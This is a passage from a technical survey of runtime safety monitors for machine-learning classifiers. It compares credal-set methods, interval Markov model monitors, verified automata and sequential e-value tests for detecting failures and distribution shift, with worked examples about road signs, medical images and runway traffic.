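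CreWare, the new method of Löhr and colleagues, makes a similar comparison with a single trained network. It removes the network's last layer and uses the remaining output, called an embedding, to find the 200 training images closest to the new one. Each gets a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. The sum of the weights is the local evidence *e*, and each label's share of the weight gives a local estimate *p̂*. The credal set contains every distribution *p* for which

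KL(*p̂* ‖ *p*) ≤ log(1/α) / *e*,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The less evidence there is nearby, the larger the set. If all the nearby training images show "80", the left-hand side is the negative logarithm of the probability of "80", so the upper probability of failure is 1 − α^(1/*e*).

| Local evidence | Upper failure probability, α = 0.95 | Upper failure probability, α = 0.5 |
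|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.401 | 0.999 |

An upper value of 0.05 corresponds to an evidence of exactly 1 when α = 0.95, which Löhr and colleagues use in most of their tests, and to 13.5 when α = 0.5. The choice of α therefore determines how much evidence an image needs to avoid an alarm.

The evidence falls quickly with distance. At the typical distance between a training image and its nearest neighbor, the weight is 0.19, so it takes about five training images at that distance to reach an evidence of 1. At twice that distance, the weight is 0.0013.

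When all the neighbors have the same label, the upper value depends only on *e*, so a monitor could raise the same alarms by comparing *e* with a threshold, without any interval. CreWare also fails if the network gives an unfamiliar image an embedding typical of familiar ones. For example, a snow-covered "60" sign embedded among the "80" signs would get a narrow interval. Löhr and colleagues list this dependence on the embeddings as a limitation.

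A credal set can also come with a coverage guarantee. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) uses calibration images that have a probability for each label, for instance from annotators who disagreed. The method scores each candidate distribution by averaging the classifier's probabilities, weighted by the candidate's own probabilities, and keeps the candidates whose score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration sets the threshold so that the set contains the true distribution with, say, 90% probability. Like other conformal guarantees, this one requires exchangeability, which distribution shift can break.

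The guarantee is also an average over images, which makes it a poor basis for alarms. With this score, the monitor can assign a higher upper failure probability to an image on which the classifier is more confident. Suppose there are two labels and the threshold is 0.7. The upper failure probability is 0.10 if the classifier gives "80" a probability of 0.75, but 0.29 if it gives "80" a probability of 0.98.

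### Why networks agree about unfamiliar images

Networks in an ensemble usually differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. If every "80" in the training data stands beside a guardrail, all five networks may learn to rely on the guardrail. They will then all misread a "30" beside a guardrail as "80", and the interval for "80" could be 0.97 to 0.99. The interval's width reflects only how much the networks differ, so it does not account for errors they share.

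Converting scores to probabilities can also hide differences. Log-odds of 6 and 8 are far apart, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.998 and 0.9997. Two networks that both score an unfamiliar image highly will therefore produce a narrow interval even if their scores differ considerably.

Löhr and colleagues tested this by training a network on BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images of blood cells. They applied 11 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths and measured the average width of the label intervals. As accuracy fell, the earlier methods' intervals barely widened, while CreWare's widened substantially. The same happened with 15 kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The widths are averages over all images, so they don't show whether the images with the widest intervals were the ones the network misclassified.

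The earlier methods did even worse when the images came from a different kind of medical examination. The table gives the AUROC for using the credal set's uncertainty to distinguish these new images from images of blood cells.

| New images | CreWare | Credal wrapper | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 0.906 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Kidney cells | 0.999 | 0.440 | 0.734 |
| Skin | 0.962 | 0.637 | 0.788 |
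| Retina photographs | 0.995 | 0.067 | 0.337 |
| Retina scans | 0.998 | 0.180 | 0.445 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.983 | 0.025 | 0.095 |

An AUROC of 0.025 means that a random ultrasound image received a higher uncertainty than a random blood-cell image only 2.5% of the time. A blood-cell classifier has no correct label for an ultrasound image, so the wrapper usually assigned lower uncertainty to the images that the classifier was certain to get wrong.

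The gap was much smaller for ordinary photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, CreWare's AUROC was 0.931 for images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, and no earlier method exceeded 0.918. For images of house numbers, CreWare's AUROC was 0.980, and no earlier method exceeded 0.972.

### Gains from intervals and gains from ensembling

An ensemble can detect unfamiliar images without intervals. The usual score is the mutual information, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the labels. The mutual information is zero when all the networks agree. For a credal set, the usual score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set.

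Wang, Faza and colleagues report results for enough combinations to separate these effects. All their networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the AUROCs below are averages over five sets of unfamiliar images.

| Ensemble | Without intervals | With intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary networks | 0.902 | 0.915 |
| Five networks trained for assumed shifts | 0.916 | 0.929 |
| Twenty ordinary networks | 0.914 | – |

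Intervals added about 0.013 to either kind of ensemble, and training for assumed shifts added slightly more. Five ordinary networks with intervals did about as well as 20 without them, which is useful for a car with limited computing power. But the ordinary ensemble and the wrapper use the same five outputs, so the gain comes from summarizing them differently. The comparison leaves out the simplest summary, one minus the average confidence.

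The benefit of training for assumed shifts may also depend on the setup. Using ten networks, Wang, Faza and colleagues measured an AUROC on CIFAR-100 of 0.921 for CreDRO and 0.911 for the wrapper. When Löhr and colleagues re-implemented CreDRO with ten networks, both methods had 0.918.

Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues found an apparently larger gain with credal deep ensembles, which had an AUROC of 0.966 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, against 0.896 for an ordinary ensemble. But the credal networks also used a different training loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intervals. In the later comparison by Wang, Faza and colleagues, credal deep ensembles of five networks averaged 0.911, slightly less than the wrapper on ordinary networks.

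Löhr and colleagues did not compare CreWare with a plain score based on the distance to the nearest training images, or with an ordinary ensemble without intervals. Their results show that comparing an image with the training data can work much better than comparing networks with one another, but they don't show whether the credal set adds anything to the distance. The tests by Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also suggest that a distance score that works well on one dataset may not work well on another.

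### Unfamiliar images and misread images

Most of these tests measure how well a method detects images from another dataset. Li and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that a classifier trained to assign labels is unsuited to this task because it is trained for a different one. As Löhr and colleagues summarize the objection, Bayesian networks and ensembles measure uncertainty about the label, and this uncertainty may be low for an image from a different distribution. They don't claim to resolve the problem, but note that CreWare explicitly compares the image with the training data.

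That reply helps if the aim is to detect unfamiliar images, but a monitor has to detect failures. Suppose 900 ordinary images have a failure rate of 1% and 100 hazy ones have a failure rate of 10%. A perfect haze detector has an AUROC of 1 and flags all 100 hazy images. It catches 10 failures, misses the other 9 and raises 90 false alarms. The tests with CIFAR-100 avoid part of this problem, because a classifier with ten labels is wrong about every image from other classes. But they still label every ordinary image as one that should pass, including those the classifier gets wrong.

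Wang, Faza and colleagues also ran a test closer to monitoring. They trained networks to recognize tumors in tissue slides from three hospitals, then tested them on slides from two other hospitals with different scanners. They rejected the images with the highest uncertainty and measured the accuracy on the rest. CreDRO did better than an ordinary ensemble, and its intervals were noticeably wider for misclassified images. With credal deep ensembles, accuracy fell as more images were rejected, because the rejected images were classified correctly more often than those kept.

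Part of the trouble may come from how researchers reduce a credal set to one number. Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker criticized the entropy difference in 2022 because, as Löhr and colleagues explain, it shrinks when a set moves toward equal probabilities, even if its intervals keep the same width. The difference is 0.32 bits for a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.08, but only 0.0035 bits for one between 0.465 and 0.535, an interval of the same width. For two labels, Hüllermeier and colleagues proposed using the width itself. The comparison hardly changed when Löhr and colleagues used the average width for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.926 for CreWare and 0.911 for the best earlier method.

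An alarm with a cost threshold *t* should compare the upper failure probability with *t* rather than rely on the interval's width, but none of these papers tests that rule. A failure probability between 0.60 and 0.62 has a narrow interval and clearly calls for an alarm, while one between 0.001 and 0.045 has a wider interval and doesn't.

### AUROC and missed alarms

A high AUROC doesn't determine how many failures a monitor misses at the threshold it uses. In the earlier normal example, where the failures' scores had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC was 0.92 and a threshold with 5% false alarms missed 36% of failures. If the failures' scores have a mean of 1.58 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC is the same but that threshold misses 55%. With a mean of 3.16 and a standard deviation of 2, the AUROC is again the same and the threshold misses 22%.

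Wang, Faza and colleagues also report false alarms at the threshold that detects 95% of unfamiliar images. With 20 networks, CreDRO's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.925, but this threshold flagged 27.6% of ordinary images. If 2% of images were unfamiliar, the threshold would produce about 19 correct detections and 270 false alarms per 1,000 images. The paper does not report this false-alarm rate for the ordinary ensemble, so readers cannot tell whether the intervals reduced false alarms at that detection rate.

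A threshold may also stop working when an engineer changes a training setting. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues varied the share of difficult images used for the lower bounds from 50% to about 97%. The AUROC for separating familiar images (CIFAR-10) from unfamiliar ones (Tiny ImageNet) stayed between 0.88 and 0.90, but average uncertainty fell from 0.36 to 0.02 bits for CIFAR-10 and from 1.50 to 0.10 bits for Tiny ImageNet. With a threshold of 0.2 bits, a familiar image of average uncertainty would trigger an alarm at one end of this range, and an unfamiliar image of average uncertainty would trigger none at the other.

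### From intervals to cautious decisions

Löhr and colleagues also tested whether credal sets lead to better decisions. Their rule applies Gamma-minimax to the part of the loss above a cutoff, which makes it focus on the largest losses. They measured the average loss over the worst 1%, 5% or 20% of cases.

On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue slides, CreWare with this rule had tail losses at least as low as those of the other methods at every level of corruption, and its advantage grew with the corruption. Its average loss was slightly higher on clean images and lower on heavily corrupted ones. But the main test used the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which can become extremely large. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, while equal probabilities for all nine labels give a loss of 2.2. A method can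 therefore reduce its tail loss just by spreading probability more evenly across the labels. Under the Brier loss, which can't exceed 2, the advantage didn't grow nearly as much with corruption. That result is more relevant to a monitor, whose losses also have a maximum.

In a simulated medical triage task, each patient was healthy, had flu or had sepsis, and the system could send them home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending a septic patient home cost 20, and admitting a healthy one cost 8. The training data contained only about 6 of some 120 septic patients with an unusual presentation. CreWare reduced the tail cost from 10.2 for an ordinary network to 6.7 but raised the average cost from 1.63 to 1.97, so the ordinary network was better by the expected-cost standard behind the threshold *t*.

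The comparison with the wrapper depended on the amount of data. With six unusual cases, applying the same rule to the wrapper's intervals sent nearly every patient to intensive care, and the average cost was about three times the ordinary network's. With 30 cases, the wrapper's tail cost was 6.36, slightly below CreWare's 6.49.

In the last task, a simulated car planned a route from recorded data. A short route crossed three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so it ended in a crash about 27% of the time. A longer route was safe. The records contained 1,000 observations of every safe cell but only *k* of each hazardous one. If none of the *k* observations was a crash, the point estimate of the crash probability was 0, while the highest crash probability in the credal set, with α = 0.15, was 1 − 0.15^(1/*k*). This is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after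 20.

Löhr and colleagues compared three planners. The first maximized expected reward under the point estimates and nearly always took the short route. The second also used point estimates but was risk-averse, minimizing the average loss over the worst tenth of outcomes. It drove into the hazard when the records were too short to contain crashes, and avoided it once they contained enough. The third used the same risk-averse objective with the credal sets and never crashed. On a larger map, the risk-averse planner with point estimates took the dangerous route with up to 67 observations per cell and became reliably safe only at 167, while the credal planner took the detour from the first observation.

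The comparison between the two risk-averse planners isolates the effect of the credal set better than any of the image tests. The detour was safer, but its expected reward was 14, compared with 20.4 for the short route despite the crashes. Löhr and colleagues didn't include a short route that was safe. By their formula, 50 observations without a crash still leave an upper value of 0.037 per cell, or about 0.11 for three cells. Crashes would then fill the worst tenth of outcomes in the planner's calculation, so the planner would take the detour even if the short route were harmless.

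## Monitors built on interval Markov models

Most of the neural monitors evaluate each image separately, but the conditions that cause failures often persist. A lens that was dirty a second ago is probably still dirty, so several poor readings in a row are stronger evidence than one. Markov models let a monitor use the whole sequence. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, by Antonina Skurka and colleagues, compares a monitor that uses a Markov model with interval probabilities to one that uses a Markov model with point estimates.

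### Hidden states and filtering

A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves between states the monitor can't see directly. The next state depends only on the present one, through fixed transition probabilities, and each state produces an observation. A perception component can supply observations in such a model. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) describes a plane coming in to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The vehicle's true position is hidden, and the monitor receives the position reported by the plane's perception module, which is sometimes wrong.

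van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, use a smaller example. From a dry stretch of road, a car moves to an icy stretch with probability 0.9 or slides off the road with probability 0.1. From an icy stretch, it moves to a dry one with probability 0.5, stays on ice with probability 0.25 or slides off with probability 0.25. A car that has left the road stays off it. The sensor reports "dry" on a dry stretch and "icy" in the other two states.

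Suppose the reports are dry, icy, icy. After the first "icy", the car is off the road with probability 0.1. One step later, it is still on ice with probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, has just slid off with probability 0.225, or was already off with probability 0.1. The second "icy" rules out a dry stretch, so the probability that the car is off the road is 0.325/0.55 = 0.59. This procedure is called filtering. In general, if *b*(*s*) is the present probability of state *s*, the monitor computes

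new *b*(*s*′) ∝ P(observation | *s*′) × Σₛ P(*s*′ | *s*) *b*(*s*)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

An alarm is more useful before the car slides, so the monitor usually estimates the risk over a horizon, a fixed number of future steps. After the reports "dry" and "icy", the risk that the car is off the road or will leave it in the next step is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325.

If the model is exactly right, this estimate has the smallest mean squared error of any estimate based on the same observations. Skurka and colleagues call a monitor that computes it the ideal monitor. Even the ideal monitor misses some failures, because different states can produce the same observations.

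### The highest risk within the bounds

An interval hidden Markov model gives each transition a lower and an upper probability. It represents the set of all ordinary models that have the same states and observations and whose probabilities lie within the bounds. The interval monitor applies the generalised Bayes rule to the whole sequence of observations and reports the highest risk under any model in the set.

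Skurka and colleagues illustrate this with three abstract states, which could stand for a clean, a wet and a cracked lens. A blue light means the lens is clean, and an orange light means it is wet or cracked. A clean lens next becomes wet with probability between 0.7 and 0.9 or cracked with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. A wet lens is never cracked one step later, and a cracked lens stays cracked. If the light is blue and then orange, the risk that the lens is cracked now or will be one step later is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the interval monitor reports the upper bound, 0.3.

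A monitor is defined as cautious if its risk estimate is at least as high as the ideal monitor's for every sequence of observations. The interval monitor is cautious whenever the true model lies within the bounds. The ideal monitor reports the risk under the true model, while the interval monitor reports the maximum risk over a set of models that includes the true one, so its estimate cannot be lower. This proof does not establish how often the bounds contain the true model.

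### Computing the maximum

A second orange light in the lens example makes the calculation harder. A wet lens dries half the time, so if *p* is the probability of a crack in the first step, the second orange light has probability *p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). The risk is then *p*/(0.5 + 0.5*p*), which has a maximum of 0.46 at *p* = 0.3. As in the blur example, the numerator and denominator must come from the same model.

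Updating the whole set after each observation would ensure this, but Junges and colleagues show that the number of extreme distributions can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. They instead copy every state for each observation and find the highest conditional probability in this larger model. The time this takes grows only polynomially. Skurka and colleagues use the same construction for interval models.

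Copying the states can make the reported risk higher than the definition requires, because the worst case can use different probabilities at different times. Suppose a vehicle waits beside a runway, drives onto it in each step with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and leaves after one step. If that probability is constant, the vehicle's chance of being on the runway at the second step is at most 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the probability can change between steps, the maximum is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The higher value keeps the monitor conservative and also covers a vehicle whose behavior varies within the bounds, but it can cause extra false alarms.

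The standard method for finding the maximum sends every run that contradicts the observations back to the start. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* that, with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, this method gave wrong results on 171 of their 318 test problems, some of which came from monitoring. Such an error could make an upper value too low, so a monitor that is cautious in theory might not be in practice.

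Their alternative tests the alarm threshold directly. The highest conditional risk exceeds a threshold λ exactly when some model in the set makes

P(danger and observations) − λ × P(observations)

positive. In the lens example with λ = 0.4, the difference at *p* = 0.3 is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.04, so the monitor raises an alarm. With λ = 0.5, the largest difference is −0.025, so it doesn't. In one airport test with 250 observations per sequence, the average computing time fell from 21.7 seconds to 0.42.

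### Learning the intervals

To learn the bounds, Skurka and colleagues adapt linearly updating intervals, a method that Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, developed for planning. Each transition starts with a wide interval and a strength *n*, which acts like a number of earlier observations. If the system visits a state *N* times and makes the transition *k* times, the new bounds are

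lower = (*n* × old lower + *k*)/(*n* + *N*), upper = (*n* × old upper + *k*)/(*n* + *N*).

The strength then increases by *N*. With a starting interval from 0 to 1, this is the imprecise beta model with *s* = *n*. The method keeps two strengths and uses the smaller one when the new frequencies fall outside the current intervals, so that surprising data have more influence. Suilen and colleagues start with intervals from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and strengths of 5 and 10. If 20 of 100 visits to a state lead to a particular transition, that transition's interval becomes 0.18 to 0.27.

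Unlike the finished monitor, the learner needs access to the true states, which a simulator can provide. The engineer also has to specify which transitions are possible, because any transition left out of the model has probability zero in every member of the set.

Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the amount of data grows without limit, if the model has the right states. With finite data, the intervals may not contain the true probabilities. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that a model learned with this method is not guaranteed to include the true model, although the method has done well in experiments.

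More data can make an interval less likely to contain the true probability, because the interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* while the sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*N*. Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and all the data arrive in one batch. The upper value is below 0.3 about 5% of the time after 100 visits and about 43% of the time after 10,000. The error after 10,000 visits is usually below 0.01, so it may not matter much, but the monitor no longer meets the condition in the proof.

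Hoeffding's inequality gives intervals that meet this condition with a chosen confidence. They extend √(log(2/γ)/(2*N*)) on either side of the observed frequency, where γ is the allowed error probability. After 100 visits, the margin is 0.16 for 99% confidence in a single transition and 0.26 for 99% confidence in all 3,878 transitions of one of the smaller models in Skurka and colleagues' experiments at once. Skurka and colleagues didn't test such intervals, so their experiments don't show how many false alarms these intervals would cause.

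### Collecting data where the risk is uncertain

Ordinary simulation mostly visits common states, so the intervals for rare states stay wide. Skurka and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest risk for a sample of observation sequences. If the average gap between the two is above a chosen limit, they collect more data for the sequences with the widest gaps. As their appendix describes, the program takes the beginning of such a sequence, draws a state the system could be in at that point, and starts new simulations from there.

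The benefit varied between the models. On a model of two robots with some variables left out, the average distance from the ideal monitor's estimates was 0.047, compared with 0.075 for the same amount of ordinary simulation. On a small airport model, the figures were 0.012 and 0.014. A weakness of the stopping rule is that it checks only whether the risk intervals are narrow, so it can accept intervals that are wrong.

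### Interval and point models on the same task

The clearest comparison of the point and interval models uses evadeV-5-3, a 1,001-state model of two robots, one of which observes the other's position. The monitor receives ten observations and estimates the risk of a collision in the next 20 steps. Skurka and colleagues learned each model ten times and tested it on 500 observation sequences. The point model used raw transition frequencies from the same number of samples as the interval model.

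The point model underestimated the ideal monitor's risk on almost half the sequences, while the interval model almost never did. An estimate equally likely to be too high or too low would also be too low about half the time, so the size of the underestimates matters more than how often they occur. Most of the point model's underestimates were small. The table gives the miss and false-alarm rates, averaged over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1.

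| Monitor | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 76.1% | 17.0% |
| Interval model | 70.6% | 21.4% |
| Point model | 76.1% | 17.1% |

The miss rates look high because most thresholds in this range are far above the 0.05 used for the road signs. The interval model missed fewer failures than the ideal monitor, so it must also have had a higher false-alarm rate. The ideal monitor ranks sequences by their true risk, and no monitor with the same observations can catch more failures at the same false-alarm rate.

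Lowering the point model's threshold could have produced almost the same result. For a fixed set of test sequences, the average miss rate equals one minus the mean risk estimate for the failures, and the average false-alarm rate equals the mean estimate for the safe sequences. The point model's means are 0.239 and 0.171. If none of its estimates is above 0.8, multiplying them all by 1.25, which is equivalent to lowering each threshold by a fifth, would give 70.1% missed failures and 21.4% false alarms. These averages can hide differences at particular thresholds, but they aren't evidence that the intervals improved the ranking. Skurka and colleagues didn't compare the monitors at equal false-alarm rates.

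Two other monitors in the study learned to predict the risk directly from observations, without a Markov model. One used regression and the other a neural network with conformal prediction. On a model of the board game snakes and ladders with some variables left out, the interval monitor missed 67.1% of failures and had 5.3% false alarms, again averaged over thresholds. The regression monitor missed 86.6% and had 6.3% false alarms. Scaling its estimates up until it missed only 67.1% would raise its false alarms to about 15%. A lower threshold can close the gap between the interval and point models but not this one, which suggests the gain comes from the Markov structure and not from the intervals.

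The Markov structure and the intervals each add computing time. On a model with 2,161 states, an estimate from 12 observations took 20 milliseconds with the interval model, 1.8 with the point model and 0.003 with regression.

### Rare states

Intervals are more likely to improve the ranking when some states are much rarer than others. To test this, Skurka and colleagues built unlikely-15, which has 15 sections that are increasingly hard to reach, each preceded by its own sequence of observations. The point model had few samples from the rarest sections and sometimes assigned a low risk to a high-risk sequence. The interval model had wide bounds there and overestimated the risk instead.

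This test is still weak evidence for using intervals. Skurka and colleagues compared intervals only with raw frequencies, but a point model with a uniform prior can also rank a rarely observed state as riskier than a well-tested one, as the rain and snow counts showed. They also selected 100 sequences with a positive risk, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the wide intervals cause in rare states that are safe.

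### Missing variables and large models

The guarantee fails if the model leaves out a variable that affects the transitions. Suppose a car slides off an icy road with probability 0.1 if it has winter tires and 0.4 if it has summer tires, and half of cars have each type. A learner that ignores tires will narrow its interval around 0.25 as data accumulate. The interval's upper bound then falls below 0.4, even if the observations suggest that this car has summer tires.

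Skurka and colleagues tested such "coarse" models by hiding some variables from the learner. On the coarse version of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor underestimated the risk on some sequences, though on fewer than the point monitor did. At some thresholds it missed more failures than the ideal monitor. On the coarse version of the small airport model, the interval monitor had a lower average miss rate than the ideal monitor (67.5% versus 71.3%) but a higher false-alarm rate (19.7% versus 16.7%). These results matter more for real deployments than the results with complete models, because an engineer can hardly list everything that affects a car or a plane.

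The two largest tests, on airport models with 10,760 and 21,520 states and sequences of 125 observations, were inconclusive. Learning the larger model in full didn't finish within 12 hours. On the smaller model and a coarse version of the larger one, every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped learning too early and that collisions were too rare in the simulations.

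### Scarce data and changed data

In all these experiments, the learning and test data came from the same simulated system. The results therefore concern scarce data, not distribution shift. If vehicles at the airport start crossing the runway more often after the monitor has learned its model, the model's intervals will still describe the old traffic. They will be narrowest for the transitions that were most common in the learning data, whether or not the probabilities of those transitions have changed.

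Suilen and colleagues suggest limiting the strength of old data, which is similar to counting each daytime image as one-hundredth of an image. In one of their planning tests, they swapped the transition probabilities partway through learning, and only linearly updating intervals with such a limit led to the best plan both before and after the change. However, they tested plans, not alarms, and their learner could observe the true states after the change, which a plane relying on a faulty perception module can't do.

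### Verified monitors for known models

van der Maas and Junges consider a different source of missed alarms. They assume that the hidden Markov model is exactly right and check whether a simple monitor makes mistakes relative to it. Their monitors are finite automata, which need only a table lookup for each new observation. In the icy-road example with a threshold of 0.25, an automaton that raises an alarm after two "icy" reports in a row is correct for sequences of up to three reports. The risk is 0.1 after dry and icy, and 0.59 after dry, icy and icy.

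Proving that an automaton is correct means ruling out errors on every sequence up to a chosen length. No known method does this quickly in all cases, but their program verified monitors on up to about 10²² sequences, in times that ranged from seconds to more than an hour. It can also search for a correct monitor by proposing an automaton, looking for a counterexample and trying another if it finds one. When they replaced the proof with tests on up to 100,000 random sequences, the resulting monitor missed alarms in 6 of 38 cases.

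Such a proof doesn't protect against a wrong model. If the car slides off a dry road with probability 0.3 instead of the modeled 0.1, the risk after a single "icy" report is 0.3, but the verified monitor raises no alarm. An interval of 0.05 to 0.3 for that transition would trigger the alarm. But if the true probability is 0.1, the interval monitor will raise a false alarm every time a dry stretch ends in ice.

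## Watching a stream: sequential tests and change detection

The Markov monitors follow a single run, using a model learned beforehand. A deployed classifier also builds up a longer record. If someone checks a random sample of its outputs every day, the engineer can track the failure rate and raise an alarm when it gets too high. These labels come from deployment, so the engineer doesn't have to guess how conditions have changed. Deciding when the evidence is strong enough is hard, because the engineer looks at the record again each time new labels arrive.

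### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

As with the robot monitors that check every step, each look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. If the engineer tests a fresh batch of labels once a month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. If the engineer instead tests the whole accumulated record each month, the chance grows more slowly because successive results are similar, but it keeps growing. Ramdas and Wang (2025) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that with most common tests, someone who keeps collecting data until the result is significant will eventually succeed, even if there is no real effect.

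In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) used simulations to test a standard lower confidence limit that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. It met this target when they computed it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as new data arrived, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

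One remedy is to divide the allowed error among the looks, for instance by giving the *k*-th look a share of 6/(π²*k*²), since these shares add up to 1. This is valid but more conservative than necessary, because it does not account for how similar successive looks are. A confidence sequence avoids much of this excess by using a series of intervals, one for each moment, with a probability of at least, say, 95% that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee only for a single moment chosen beforehand.

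### Betting against an acceptable failure rate

Many confidence sequences come from imaginary bets. Suppose the engineer starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the failure rate is above 0.05. Each misread sign doubles the money, and each correct reading multiplies it by 0.947. If the rate is exactly 0.05, the average factor is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1, so on average the engineer gains nothing, and at lower rates the engineer loses money.

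The monitor raises an alarm when the engineer's wealth reaches 20. If the failure rate is acceptable, no stopping rule can raise the engineer's average wealth above the initial 1, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however often the engineer checks. In general, if the alarm threshold is 1/α, the probability of a false alarm over the whole deployment is at most α.

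The engineer's wealth is an e-process. This means that it is never negative and that, if the tested hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the engineer stops. To get a confidence sequence, the engineer bets separately against each possible failure rate and keeps the rates against which the wealth has never reached 20.

If the true rate is 0.10, the alarm comes after about 160 checked signs on average. But the same bet loses money in the long run at any rate below about 0.072, so a rise to 0.06 may never cause an alarm. Practical methods therefore adjust the stakes as data arrive.

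A sequential test can need less data than a test with a fixed sample size. Ramdas and Wang compare the two for telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with error rates of about 5% in both directions. The best fixed-size test needs 280 tosses, while a sequential test needs about 139 on average. However, that sequential test can also stop by accepting that the coin is fair. A monitor can't do this, because the failure rate might rise later.

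### Tracking the risk with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas turned these ideas into a monitor for deployed models. It computes an upper confidence bound on the model's risk under the original conditions, and uses a confidence sequence to compute a lower bound on its average risk since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. If the average risk has not risen by more than that tolerance, this can happen only if at least one of the bounds is wrong, so the false-alarm probability is at most the sum of their error probabilities. The proof requires independent observations and a loss with a known maximum, but it allows any kind of shift, including one that keeps changing.

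The comparison makes the monitor less sensitive. In one of their simulations, the upper bound from 1,000 original data points was about 0.025 above the measured risk. With a tolerance of 0.05, the lower bound on the new risk had to exceed the old measurement by about 0.075 before the monitor raised an alarm.

In a test on handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas set the monitor to detect a 10-point rise in the error rate. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digits within the image consistently caused a rise that large, although it looks like the mildest one to a human. In another test, they added three levels of fog to photographs for a classifier that outputs a set of possible labels. They tolerated a 5-point drop in how often the set contained the correct label, and only the heaviest fog consistently caused a larger drop.

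The monitor can also use a fixed limit, such as the cost threshold of 0.05 for road signs. It then ignores shifts that don't change the right decision, as does RADAR, the August 2026 method of Zheng and colleagues described earlier.

Averaging the risk since deployment can hide a recent change, just as the long daytime record hid the higher failure rate at night. The engineer can instead start a new test at every observation and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. But this no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ observations, where δ is the error level of each test. Podkopaev and Ramdas take this result from Gary Lorden. At δ = 0.05 that minimum is only 20 observations, so the engineer would need a much smaller δ.

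### Fewer labels, or none

Labels are expensive, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* supplements them with labels from a second model. For example, a classifier might disagree with a larger network on 6% of the unchecked signs. On 100 checked signs, it might disagree four times but be wrong five times. The corrected failure rate is then 0.06 + 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.07. The correction removes the second model's bias on average, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if that model is poor. A good second model makes the estimate less variable, which tightens the lower bound.

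The experiments used one real label and 15 unlabelled inputs per time step, with a total false-alarm probability of up to 25%. The table gives the approximate step of each event.

| Task | Average risk exceeds the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying noisy photographs | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Language model answering questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

The second model shortened the delay by a fifth in the first task and by about an eighth in the second. In the question-answering task, the difficult questions began at step 200, so even the faster alarm came 300 steps after the change. The average alarm time in that task ranged from about 509 with the weakest second model to 450 with the strongest. A method that used no real labels raised no alarm during the photograph test.

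*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the first one's errors, so it needs no labels from deployment. The method relies on the rough order of these predictions, not their size, so it uses labelled data to choose a cutoff and then tracks how many inputs exceed it. Suppose the second model flags 1.2% of the original signs, and the classifier misreads two-thirds of those flagged signs. False flags then make up 0.4% of all signs. If the second model later flags 6% of signs, and false flags still make up no more than 0.4%, the failure rate is at least 5.6%, apart from sampling error.

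Without labels, the engineer can't check that last condition. Snow might make the second model flag signs that the classifier reads correctly, which would cause a false alarm. If the classifier instead starts misreading signs that the second model doesn't flag, the flagged share stays the same and the monitor misses the change, which is worse for safety than a false alarm. D3M, the disagreement monitor discussed earlier, also needs no deployment labels but makes different assumptions.

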